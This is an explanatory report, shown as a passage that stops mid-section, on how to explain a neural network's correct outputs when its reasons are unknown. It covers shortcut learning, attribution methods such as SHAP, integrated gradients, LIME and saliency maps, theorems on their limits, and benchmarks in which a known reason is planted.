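# Explaining a neural network's correct outputs when its reasons are unknown

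## Correct answers without stated reasons

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which engineers tune on examples instead of writing out rules. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) tuned such networks on photographs of the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the tuned network can tell which is which about 97 times in 100. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tested 26 eye doctors, who did no better than chance at telling men's retinas from women's. The network outputs a score for the patient's sex but does not indicate which vessels, colours or shapes the score depends on.

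Researchers have built many methods for explaining such answers after the fact. People disagree about how well these methods work and about whether anyone needs an explanation before trusting the answers.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Training adjusts a network according to its outputs. Poplin and colleagues used a network with 22 million weights, which are adjustable numbers that start at random values. The training program takes a photograph, compares the network's prediction with the patient's recorded sex, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error on that photograph. It repeats this over the whole collection and stops when accuracy on a held-back set no longer improves. The program uses the recorded sex at every step but is never given any statement about anatomy, so the network can come to rely on any feature that lowers the error.

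Here, a feature is something an output may depend on, either a property of the input, such as the width of a blood vessel in the photograph, or a pattern inside the network that represents such a property. The reason for an output is the features and computation that produced it, whether or not anyone can state them.

A network's correct answers can fit several different rules. In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. On new pictures with the same layout, all three rules give correct answers, and the network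 did very well. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been going by position.

Position was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but fails when conditions change. The correct answers it produced on the first test were still correct. Geirhos and colleagues found the shortcut because they had a rule in mind for the network to follow and knew what to vary. Nobody has such a rule for the retina, and it is much less clear which changes to the photograph would be a fair test.

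Training on the same data can produce models that rely on different features. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind. They trained a hundred versions of BERT, a language model from Google, to rate how similar two sentences are, changing only the random seeds. All the versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. For many professions, they then tested whether each version rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The answers had a correlation of 0.7 with American employment statistics in some versions and only 0.3 in others, a difference that the versions' scores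 on the ordinary test did not reveal.

Testing may not reveal that two models rely on different features, because such models can give effectively the same output on every input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Its networks take the position of a pixel and return its colour, so a single image shows a network's output for every input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred networks by picking the images they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layout, using the usual error-reducing steps, until it drew an effectively identical skull.

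They then compared the networks' activations, the lists of numbers a network holds at each layer while it processes an input. For one pixel of the skull, a layer's activation has one value per neuron, and plotting a neuron's values over all pixels makes a picture. In the bred network, these pictures are symmetric from early on, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, they form a patchwork, and the left-right symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth wider, whereas in the trained network it smears the picture. This is a toy domain, and the two networks came from very different searches, so the comparison is weak evidence about how common such differences are in large models. But it shows that we can know every output of a network without knowing the reason for them.

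### Why having the weights is not having a reason

A network's reasons are hard to find even for someone who can read every weight and follow every multiplication. Buijsman (2026) identifies two obstacles in *Accuracy is not all you need!*. There are too many operations for a person to survey, and the operations are sub-symbolic, meaning that an individual calculation doesn't represent anything a person could readily name.

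Either obstacle can occur without the other. A decision tree with a million branches is too long to take in, but each branch tests a plain condition, such as whether the patient is over sixty. A network of thirty neurons fits on a page, but its weights are still unlabeled. The retinal network has both problems, and a faster way to read weights would help only with its size.

Opacity is also relative to the observer. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. On that definition, studying a network can make it less opaque without changing its weights.

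### Three questions that sound alike

Someone who asks why a network gave a certain answer may want to know any of these things:

1. Which features did the model use?
2. Why does using those features give correct answers?
3. May one rely on the answers without knowing either?

The first question is about the network, the second about the world, and the third about what justifies a belief or a decision. Geirhos and colleagues describe a case in which all three can be answered. A network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, then did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for example from a metal token visible in the image. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital was a fairly good predictor of the diagnosis. Because researchers know which feature the network used and why it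 worked, they know not to rely on the network at other hospitals.

Learning which feature a network relies on usually does not explain why that feature predicts the outcome. If the retinal network turned out to depend on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, nobody would yet know why that region differs between men and women. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) argues that a person who learns from a network that a thunderstorm will come understands why only if they have a largely correct explanation, accept it with justification, and can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened under slightly different conditions. A forecast alone provides none of this. The network's weights might contain an explanation, but Beisbart argues that scientists typically do not know whether they do, so they can neither accept the explanation nor use it. He grants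 that scientists may still extract useful clues from a network during a longer investigation.

Some defend relying on unexplained answers by appealing to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can give reasons for it. Buijsman disputes that accuracy alone justifies using a model.

Even the most technical question, which features the network used, is easy to answer too quickly. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, examined five collections of recordings that researchers use to detect conditions such as depression and Parkinson's disease from speech. They ran the same kind of classifier on full recordings and on the stretches without speech. For dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscles, one version scored 0.90 on the silence and 0.87 on the full audio, where 1 is perfect. On one Parkinson's collection, however, the same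 type of input gave 0.46 for silence and 0.74 for full recordings. The dysarthria collection also has only 15 speakers, of whom about three were left for testing.

If the dysarthria figure holds up, the silence carries information about the diagnosis, perhaps through the microphone or the room, which a classifier could use as a shortcut. To check whether a classifier given the full recordings does this, Jouaiti and Ma used an attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. Measures of loudness ranked highest, and loudness can depend on where the microphone stood. So they evened out the loudness and ran the classifier again. The apparent reason changed, with other features now ranked highest, but the score was almost the same, at 0.83 compared with 0.82 on the untouched full recordings.

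### Explanations made after training

That attribution is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output made after training by a method that was not part of the model. A heatmap that colours the regions of a photograph by their supposed importance is another. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) contrast such methods with models that people can read by design, such as a short list of explicit rules. They prefer readable models where feasible, but nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent of many modern models, including large language models.

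A post-hoc explanation can describe a different network from the one it is meant to explain. Poplin and colleagues published heatmaps for their retinal predictions, but the method needed a different design, so they made the heatmaps with separate, smaller networks trained on the same photographs. The BERT experiment gives some reason to doubt that two networks trained on the same data use the same features, let alone two of different designs.

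A mechanistic explanation describes the steps inside the network that turn the input into the output. In an image-drawing network like Kumar's, for example, one neuron might compute a bell curve of the horizontal position, which has the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, and later neurons might use that value to draw both halves of the face at once.

The standard way to test such an explanation is ablation, which means replacing part of a network's activity with a neutral or different value and seeing what changes. If the bell curve explanation is right, fixing that neuron at a constant should disturb both halves of the face. A change in only the left half would show that the explanation is wrong.

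### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince everyone who reads it and still misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were conflating faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, with plausibility, the degree to which it seems right to a person. In cases where the pneumonia network relied on the metal token, a heatmap highlighting the lungs would be plausible but unfaithful, while one highlighting the token would be faithful even though it would look like a malfunction.

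Whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning matters most when people act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

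People's opinion of an explanation cannot show whether it is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they would not need the explanation if they already knew how the model worked. Better decisions cannot show this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by learning to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

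One way to test an explanation against the model is an erasure test. The experimenter deletes the words that the explanation ranks as most important and checks whether the decision changes, or deletes the least important ones and checks that it does not. This method relies on the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing, that the parts of the input contribute independently. The assumption fails when either of two words would be enough for the decision, because deleting only one changes nothing even though the model responds to both.

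Another kind of test counts an explanation method as unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same predictions. This assumes that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. Kumar's two skull networks are a problem for this test because they produce the same output in different ways, so a faithful method should explain them differently.

Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation method would ever be judged strictly faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They called for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, perhaps for particular tasks or kinds of input. Researchers have not yet achieved this. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they still measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between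 tasks and models.

Everyday practice is even less rigorous. Moshkovitz and colleagues conducted a small survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Nearly a quarter had either not checked faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that faithfulness is usually necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can be correct but too coarse to use. An example would be "the network responded to the pixels."

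### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on these questions comes from very different kinds of work, and people often cite one kind of result as if it were another.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | Limits that hold for every method of a given type | How much the limits matter for a particular network |
| Experiments with planted reasons | Whether a method finds a reason that the experimenters built in | Whether it finds reasons that nobody planted |
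| Networks taken apart | The steps behind an output, with ablation as a check | Whether the account covers other inputs and larger networks |
| Models' reports on themselves | Whether stated reasons follow changes that experimenters make to the input | The real reason where nobody has made such a change |
| Scientific case studies | Whether people can find a measurable feature behind a model's success | Whether the model used that same feature |
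| Experiments on people | Whether explanations improve decisions | Whether the explanations are faithful |
| Records of systems in use | How often the answers are right in working conditions | Why they are right, and whether that will last |
| Philosophical argument | What would justify relying on an unexplained answer | Whether a given system meets the standard |

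## What can be proved about crediting input features

Researchers have proved more about attribution than about most other post-hoc explanations because an attribution is one number per feature, so they can work out what those numbers determine about a function without training a network.

### Dividing an output among the features

Credit is easy to divide among input features when each one contributes separately to the output. Suppose a model values a flat at 2,000 euros per square metre, plus 10,000 euros for a balcony. It values a 60-square-metre flat with a balcony at 30,000 euros more than a 50-square-metre flat without one. The area accounts for 20,000 euros of that difference and the balcony for 10,000. But if a balcony added more value to a larger flat, part of the difference would come from the two features together, and an attribution method would need a rule for splitting that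 part between them.

The smaller flat is the baseline, the input that the method compares with. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof that a complete division needs a baseline. If a model returns 5 for every input, no feature affects the output, so every share should be zero, but then the shares cannot add up to 5. They can only add up to a difference between two outputs.

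The best-known splitting rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, crediting each with the change in output at its turn. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in a set S have their actual values, and d for the number of features. The share of feature i is

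φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies this rule to a model's predictions. Its users must choose what to give the model in place of an absent feature. One option is to fill in values from other cases at random, which may produce unrealistic inputs such as a one-room flat of 200 square metres. Another is to use only values that fit the features present, which requires knowing how the features are related. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two options give different Shapley values unless the features are independent.

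Integrated gradients, also from 2017, moves all the features at once, along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

At each point on the line, the method takes the slope of the output with respect to feature i. It averages these slopes and multiplies the average by the distance that feature i moved.

Both methods are complete, meaning the shares sum to the output minus the baseline output. For Shapley values, this holds because the steps in any one order lead from the baseline to the input. Both methods are also linear. If one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attribution is the sum of theirs, and doubling a model's output doubles every share.

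*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates the classical theorem that made the Shapley value popular. Among rules that use only the numbers v(S), the Shapley value is the only one that is complete and linear, assigns zero credit to a feature that never changes the output, and does not depend on the features' names.

### Equal shares for AND and OR

None of these properties determines what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a lender might consider whether an applicant has a steady job and whether they have a guarantor. An AND rule requires both, while an OR rule requires at least one. For an applicant who has both, the input is (1,1), and the baseline is (0,0).

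| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Output with the job alone | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to the job if it comes first | 0 | 1 |
| Credit to the job if it comes second | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the job | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output if the applicant loses the job | 0 | 1 |

The guarantor's figures are the same, so the attribution is (1/2, 1/2) under both rules. But an applicant who loses their job would lose the loan under AND and keep it under OR.

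Integrated gradients also gives each input a share of 1/2 for both AND and OR. With AND written as x₁x₂ and OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is x₂ for AND and 1 − x₂ for OR, and both average 1/2 on the line from (0,0) to (1,1). Changing the baseline changes the shares. For AND with the baseline (1,0), an applicant who has a job but no guarantor, the shares are (0,1), because the baseline and the input both include the job.

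An even split is a sensible way to share credit. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), which divides an investment result among the decisions behind it, discusses two features that achieve nothing separately and a lot together, and two features that duplicate each other. Equal credit seems intuitively right in both cases. But a feature's share of the credit can mislead someone who reads it as a forecast of what changing that feature would do.

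*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Sejong Oh, 2026) separates two effects that the Shapley value combines. A feature's standalone effect is the change in output when it alone moves from the baseline to its actual value. Its in-context effect is the drop in output when it moves back to the baseline and the other features keep their actual values. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of these effects. The job has a standalone effect of 0 and an in-context effect of 1 under AND, and the values are reversed under OR.

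Subtracting the standalone effect from the in-context effect gives an interaction value, which can be +1 for AND and −1 for OR. But AND can also give −1, as it does when an applicant with a job and no guarantor is compared with someone who has a guarantor and no job. Adding a job to the comparison case would secure the loan, so the job's standalone effect is 1. The actual applicant would be refused with or without the job, so its in-context effect is 0. The interaction value is therefore −1, as it was for OR, but here the job makes no difference because the guarantor is missing, while under OR it made no difference because the guarantor was enough.

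Oh therefore labels each feature by how it acts, for example as amplified, redundant or switched off by another feature. On eight real datasets, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values had different labels. The exact percentages don't mean much, because the labels depend partly on how small an effect must be for the user to ignore it, but AND and OR are clearly not a rare exception.

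Features can also get equal shares when the output is much more sensitive to one than to another. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) shows that in some non-additive models every feature gets the same share, whatever its value. For example, suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero in the data. For the input (100, 0.01), the output is 1. The output averages zero if either feature is absent, so each feature gets a share of 1/2. But adding 1 to the first feature raises the output by 0.01, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 100.

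Attributions can rank features in the wrong order, at least on one definition of relevance. In logic-based work on explanation, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features from four up, some yes-or-no functions have inputs where an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The proof constructs these functions, so it doesn't show how often trained models resemble them.

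Another complaint is that attribution methods credit features that have no statistical association with what the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that do this. Suppose a model predicts illness from a person's voice. One microphone records the voice plus the hum of a fan, and another records only the hum. A good model subtracts the second recording from the first, so these methods give the hum some of the credit, even though it has nothing to do with the speaker. The hum deserves that credit under this report's definition of a reason, because the model does use it, but the credit doesn't show that the hum is associated with illness.

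### Why some attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond the single pair of functions AND and OR to prove a much more general result about every complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The result concerns whether someone who sees only the attribution can tell how the model behaves near the input.

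One feature is enough to see the idea. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose that the attribution is 2. Completeness means that the output at 1 is 2 higher than the output at 0. At least three functions fit, all of them zero at the baseline:

- A straight line rises steadily from 0 to 2 and keeps rising after that.
- A second function climbs to 2 by the time the feature reaches 0.9, then stays flat.
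- A third climbs to 2.1 at 0.9, then falls through 2 at the input and on to 1.9 at 1.1.

The attribution is 2 in all three cases, even though the output near the input rises in the first, stays the same in the second and falls in the third.

The construction extends to many features by adding up functions of one feature each. SHAP and integrated gradients are linear, so the attribution of the sum equals the sum of the attributions, and both methods credit each function to the feature it uses. One can therefore choose each feature's share and its behaviour near the input separately. If the baseline is a collection of inputs, the construction matches the average output over the collection instead of the output at one point.

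This construction assumes that the class of possible models includes functions with such bends, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the neighbourhood is small enough to leave room for the bends between it and the baseline.

Suppose a rejected applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower their score. Any rule that uses only the attribution must treat the rising and falling functions alike. If it outputs "raise" with probability p, it is right with probability p on the rising function and 1 − p on the falling one. So in the worst case, the two success rates cannot add up to more than 1, which a coin flip achieves without using the model. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to tests of whether a model relies on a spurious feature, and to recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a different decision.

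This argument does not apply to the plain gradient, which is the slope of the output at the input itself. The gradient is 2 for the straight line, 0 for the flat function and −1 for the falling one. It is not complete, so the baseline does not constrain it. It correctly describes the effect of small enough changes to the input, but it is not a reliable guide to larger ones. For questions about the neighbourhood of an input, completeness is part of the problem, although people often advertise it as a virtue of an attribution method.

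Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. For the applicant, this means raising the income in the file by various amounts and recording the scores. This works without assuming that the attribution reflects the model's local behaviour.

### Ranking features that carry the same information

Many people who use attributions care only about the order of the features, such as which one matters most. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show that the order runs into trouble when features are strongly correlated. They start from three properties that one might want in a ranking:

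- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger.
- It is stable if it stays the same when one retrains the model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with shares that sum to the output.

No feature ranking can be faithful, complete and stable if feature A has the larger attribution in one model and feature B has the larger attribution in another, equally good model. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say A above B. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model in which B has the larger attribution.

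The hard part is showing that such pairs of models exist, which Caraker and colleagues do with a symmetry argument. If swapping A and B throughout the data leaves all its statistics unchanged, then for any model that relies on A there is another that relies on B in the same way. The second model makes exactly as many errors, and its attributions for A and B are swapped. A training procedure with no built-in preference is equally likely to produce either model, so each feature is equally likely to be ranked above the other.

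Their example is a lender's model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining it with a different random seed could change which of the two appears as the main reason for a refusal. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of variation between versions of BERT.

The result may not hold for two correlated features if A predicts the outcome clearly better than B, because every good model may then rank A first. Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unevenly the credit should be split, using stronger assumptions than the theorem does. For gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees in sequence, their formula predicts that the favoured feature gets about 5.3 times the credit of its partner at a correlation of 0.9. In their simulations, the ratio of how often the trees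 used each feature was about 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three splits deep.

They propose giving up completeness. This means training at least 25 models, averaging their attributions and reporting a tie where the average does not clearly favour either feature. The result is a stable account of what the training procedure tends to produce, but it doesn't explain the model that made a particular decision, which may rely almost entirely on one of the tied features. Someone who only cares about that model can give up stability instead, which the theorem allows.

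Caraker and colleagues take the attribution as given, so a ranking can be faithful in their sense even when the attribution misdescribes the model. They also describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that no attribution method can have both completeness and linearity. That is wrong, since the Shapley value has both.

### How much one explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution answers a particular question. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) test whether several kinds of explanation at least narrow down what the model might be.

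Günther and colleagues imagine someone who knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. Seeing the model's output for one input rules out the functions that give a different output. Seeing an explanation then rules out the functions that have a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set of functions is less complex than the set left by the output alone.

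Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the best function in the set can match random labels. Points are scattered at random, a coin toss labels each one +1 or −1, and the closeness of the best match is averaged over many tosses. A set that can match any labels contains functions that do practically anything, so someone who knows only that the model is in that set knows very little about what the model does elsewhere.

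For linear functions, a gradient is as informative as possible, because the output and slope at one point determine the whole function. If the functions can also have tiny, steep wiggles on top of the straight line, the gradient at a point may describe only the wiggle there, and it stops being informative. The gradient is also uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, because one can take a function that matches the random labels and bend it in a tiny region around the input until it has the required slope.

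SHAP can be uninformative even though it evaluates the model far from the input. With the usual way of filling in absent features, an input's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A decision tree of unlimited depth can match random labels at other points using regions small enough to exclude all the points that share a value. SHAP is therefore uninformative for deep trees, but it is informative for trees of limited depth, which don't have enough branches to do this.

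The result also holds for models that add up one deep tree per feature, even though SHAP is exact for these models. It recovers each feature's contribution to the output minus that feature's average contribution. But knowing the contribution of an income of 40,000 does not reveal the contribution of an income of 41,000 if the tree's output can jump anywhere in between.

Explanations that cover a whole region of inputs are more informative. One kind is a rule, such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments", with a guarantee that every case fitting it gets the same decision. Another is the closest input that gets a different decision, which implies that no closer input would change it. Both are informative even for very rich classes of functions. So is a gradient that is guaranteed to change only slowly nearby, if the function's steepness is also limited. In practice, software that searches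 for an input with a different decision usually finds a nearby one without showing that it is the closest, and this weaker result is uninformative for rich classes.

These exceptions make the paper's title too strong, since a complex function can have an informative explanation if the explanation includes a guarantee. But for a complicated model, the region where the decision stays the same may be tiny, and a guarantee about a tiny region still counts as informative under the definition. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much information an explanation gives to later work.

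### The cost of finding an explanation

Günther and colleagues assume that someone can compute each explanation exactly, but often nobody can. The Shapley formula requires the model's output for every set of features. There are about a million sets for 20 features, and each additional feature doubles that number. Exact shortcuts exist for ensembles of trees, but for most other models SHAP uses a sample of the sets.

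Logic-based explanations can also be hard to compute. One kind is a small sufficient subset, a small set of features whose values fix the output whatever values the other features take. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares finding such a set for one input with finding one that works for all inputs. For decision trees, finding a set for all inputs takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. Finding one for a single input is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. For neural networks too, the problem is harder for one input than for all inputs.

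The OR rule shows why it can be easier to find the smallest sufficient set of features for all applicants than for one. A set that works for every applicant must contain the job and the guarantor, because each decides the outcome for somebody. One can find this set by checking each feature and keeping those that change the outcome for anyone. For an applicant who has both a job and a guarantor, however, either feature is sufficient without the other. With many features, one applicant may have a huge number of overlapping sufficient sets, and discarding features one by one can leave a set much larger than the smallest one.

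*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) traces the difference to a regular structure in the global problem, where the contribution of one more feature changes in a consistent direction as the set grows. This makes efficient search with guarantees possible even for neural networks. The local problem lacks that structure and is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) even in very simplified settings. Patients and loan applicants usually want to know about their own case, which requires solving the local problem.

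Looking inside the network doesn't avoid the problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that carry out one task. Nick Oh (2024) reports in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that they found this search to be typically NP-hard or worse.

### From a class of functions to one network

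Hardness results like these concern the worst case. A problem can be NP-hard even if it is easy for most networks people train, so failing to find a short explanation for a particular network does not show that none exists.

Bilodeau and colleagues also rely on worst cases. Their argument depends on functions that switch between rising and falling somewhere between the baseline and the input, and training may rarely produce them. If most trained networks rose or fell steadily, the sign of a SHAP value would usually be a good guide to the effect of a small change. Only tests on trained networks, including tests in which experimenters plant the true reason, can establish how often such switches occur.

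Nick Oh makes a broader defence of post-hoc explanations in scientific research. He accepts that they are approximations, but argues that they can still lead to knowledge if scientists use them to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses against the world. He cites Bilodeau and colleagues in support of methods designed for a specific task. His account of how an attribution could be useful seems right to me, but it means that nearly all of the justification comes from the test rather than the attribution.

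Günther and colleagues also address the objection that an explanation of one decision need not reveal anything about the rest of the function. They reply that every practical method already probes the model at other inputs, so its results depend on what the model does there. They add that uninformative explanations do not help, however many one collects.

That last claim shows how strict their definition is. Suppose someone makes 20,000 independent, random small alterations to an applicant's file and runs the model on each. The list of outputs would count as uninformative for a rich class, because the class contains functions that match the whole list and do anything elsewhere. Yet the list can be used to estimate how often such alterations change the decision, and the estimate will be within about 0.7 percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time, however complicated the model is. The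 definition depends on which functions the outputs rule out for certain, while the estimate only has to be right on average over the kind of alteration sampled.

Choosing the alterations is easier for a loan file than for a photograph of the retina, because raising an income by 1,000 euros produces another plausible applicant. For the photograph, an attribution might suggest where to start, for instance by highlighting the optic disc. But the theorems imply that other networks could have the same attribution and respond differently to a change in that region, so someone has to change the region and run the network Poplin and colleagues trained again to find out how it responds.

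## Tests in which the true reason was planted

To measure how often explanation methods fail on trained networks, experimenters need networks whose reasons are already known. They usually plant the reason by building or training a model so that it has to use a certain feature, then check whether the method finds that feature.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a test using photographs of two similar bird species. The experimenter relabels each photograph by tossing a coin, so that nothing in the photographs predicts the label, then adds a watermark to every photograph with a positive label and trains a network on the result. If the network gets over 95% of new photographs right, it must be using the watermark. An attribution mainly to the beak is then wrong, even if it looks sensible.

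This is the nearest thing to a ground truth for explanations, because the network's accuracy proves that it uses the watermark, without relying on another explanation method. The coin tosses are essential because without them a network could answer correctly without using the planted feature. In an earlier benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained networks to recognise backgrounds and expected attributions to credit a foreground object that was correlated with the label. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could ignore the object and rely on the background alone. Even with the coin tosses, the experimenter knows only which pixels the network depends on, not the steps that turn them into an answer.

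### Saliency maps and LIME

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a network's score for one class, such as "wolf". In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the plain gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to every pixel, using the backward calculation that training uses for the weights. They drop the signs, keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and display the result as brightness.

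Later methods change the calculation. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the photograph. Guided backpropagation discards negative values at each layer as it works backward through the network. GradCAM calculates slopes at the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which needs no access to the weights. It fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one, to the network's behaviour near one input:

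1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of pieces deleted or greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which pieces are present, using no more than about ten pieces. Its coefficients are the explanation.

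*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the explanation is uncertain because the copies are random, and that users easily overlook this. The choice of pieces also limits the explanations LIME can produce. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", where no particular patch is responsible for the label.

"Why Should I Trust You?" first tested LIME on decision trees and short linear formulas, which are easy to understand without it. Each model used at most ten words to judge a product review. LIME's explanations, also ten words long, contained over 90% of the words that the models used.

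They then deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It labelled new photographs "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow labelled as a wolf, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible reason for its predictions. After the students saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking again. Snow is also easy to recognise as a bad reason once a picture highlights it.

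### Random weights and shuffled labels

A saliency map can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, drawing new maps after each step. A map that describes what the network learned should change a lot, and the maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM did. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

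In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes in a handwritten digit. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

The maps from integrated gradients still showed a bird after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the pattern of positive and negative credit no longer matched the original. The method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so the photograph appears in the map even when the slopes are meaningless.

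These tests can expose a method that ignores the network, but they are a poor way to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a map of pure noise would score very well, because it changes completely each time. They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely. If the early layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, randomising the later layers can't make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay dark in the maps from before and after randomisation. When they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. The task also affects which methods pass. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images with several objects, plain and guided backpropagation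 both passed a modified version of the test.

### Watermarked birds and beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on relabelled bird photographs, each with one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks reached 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the credit should fall inside the region that the alteration can affect. This applies to unaltered photographs too, because a missing watermark can be a network's reason for a negative answer.

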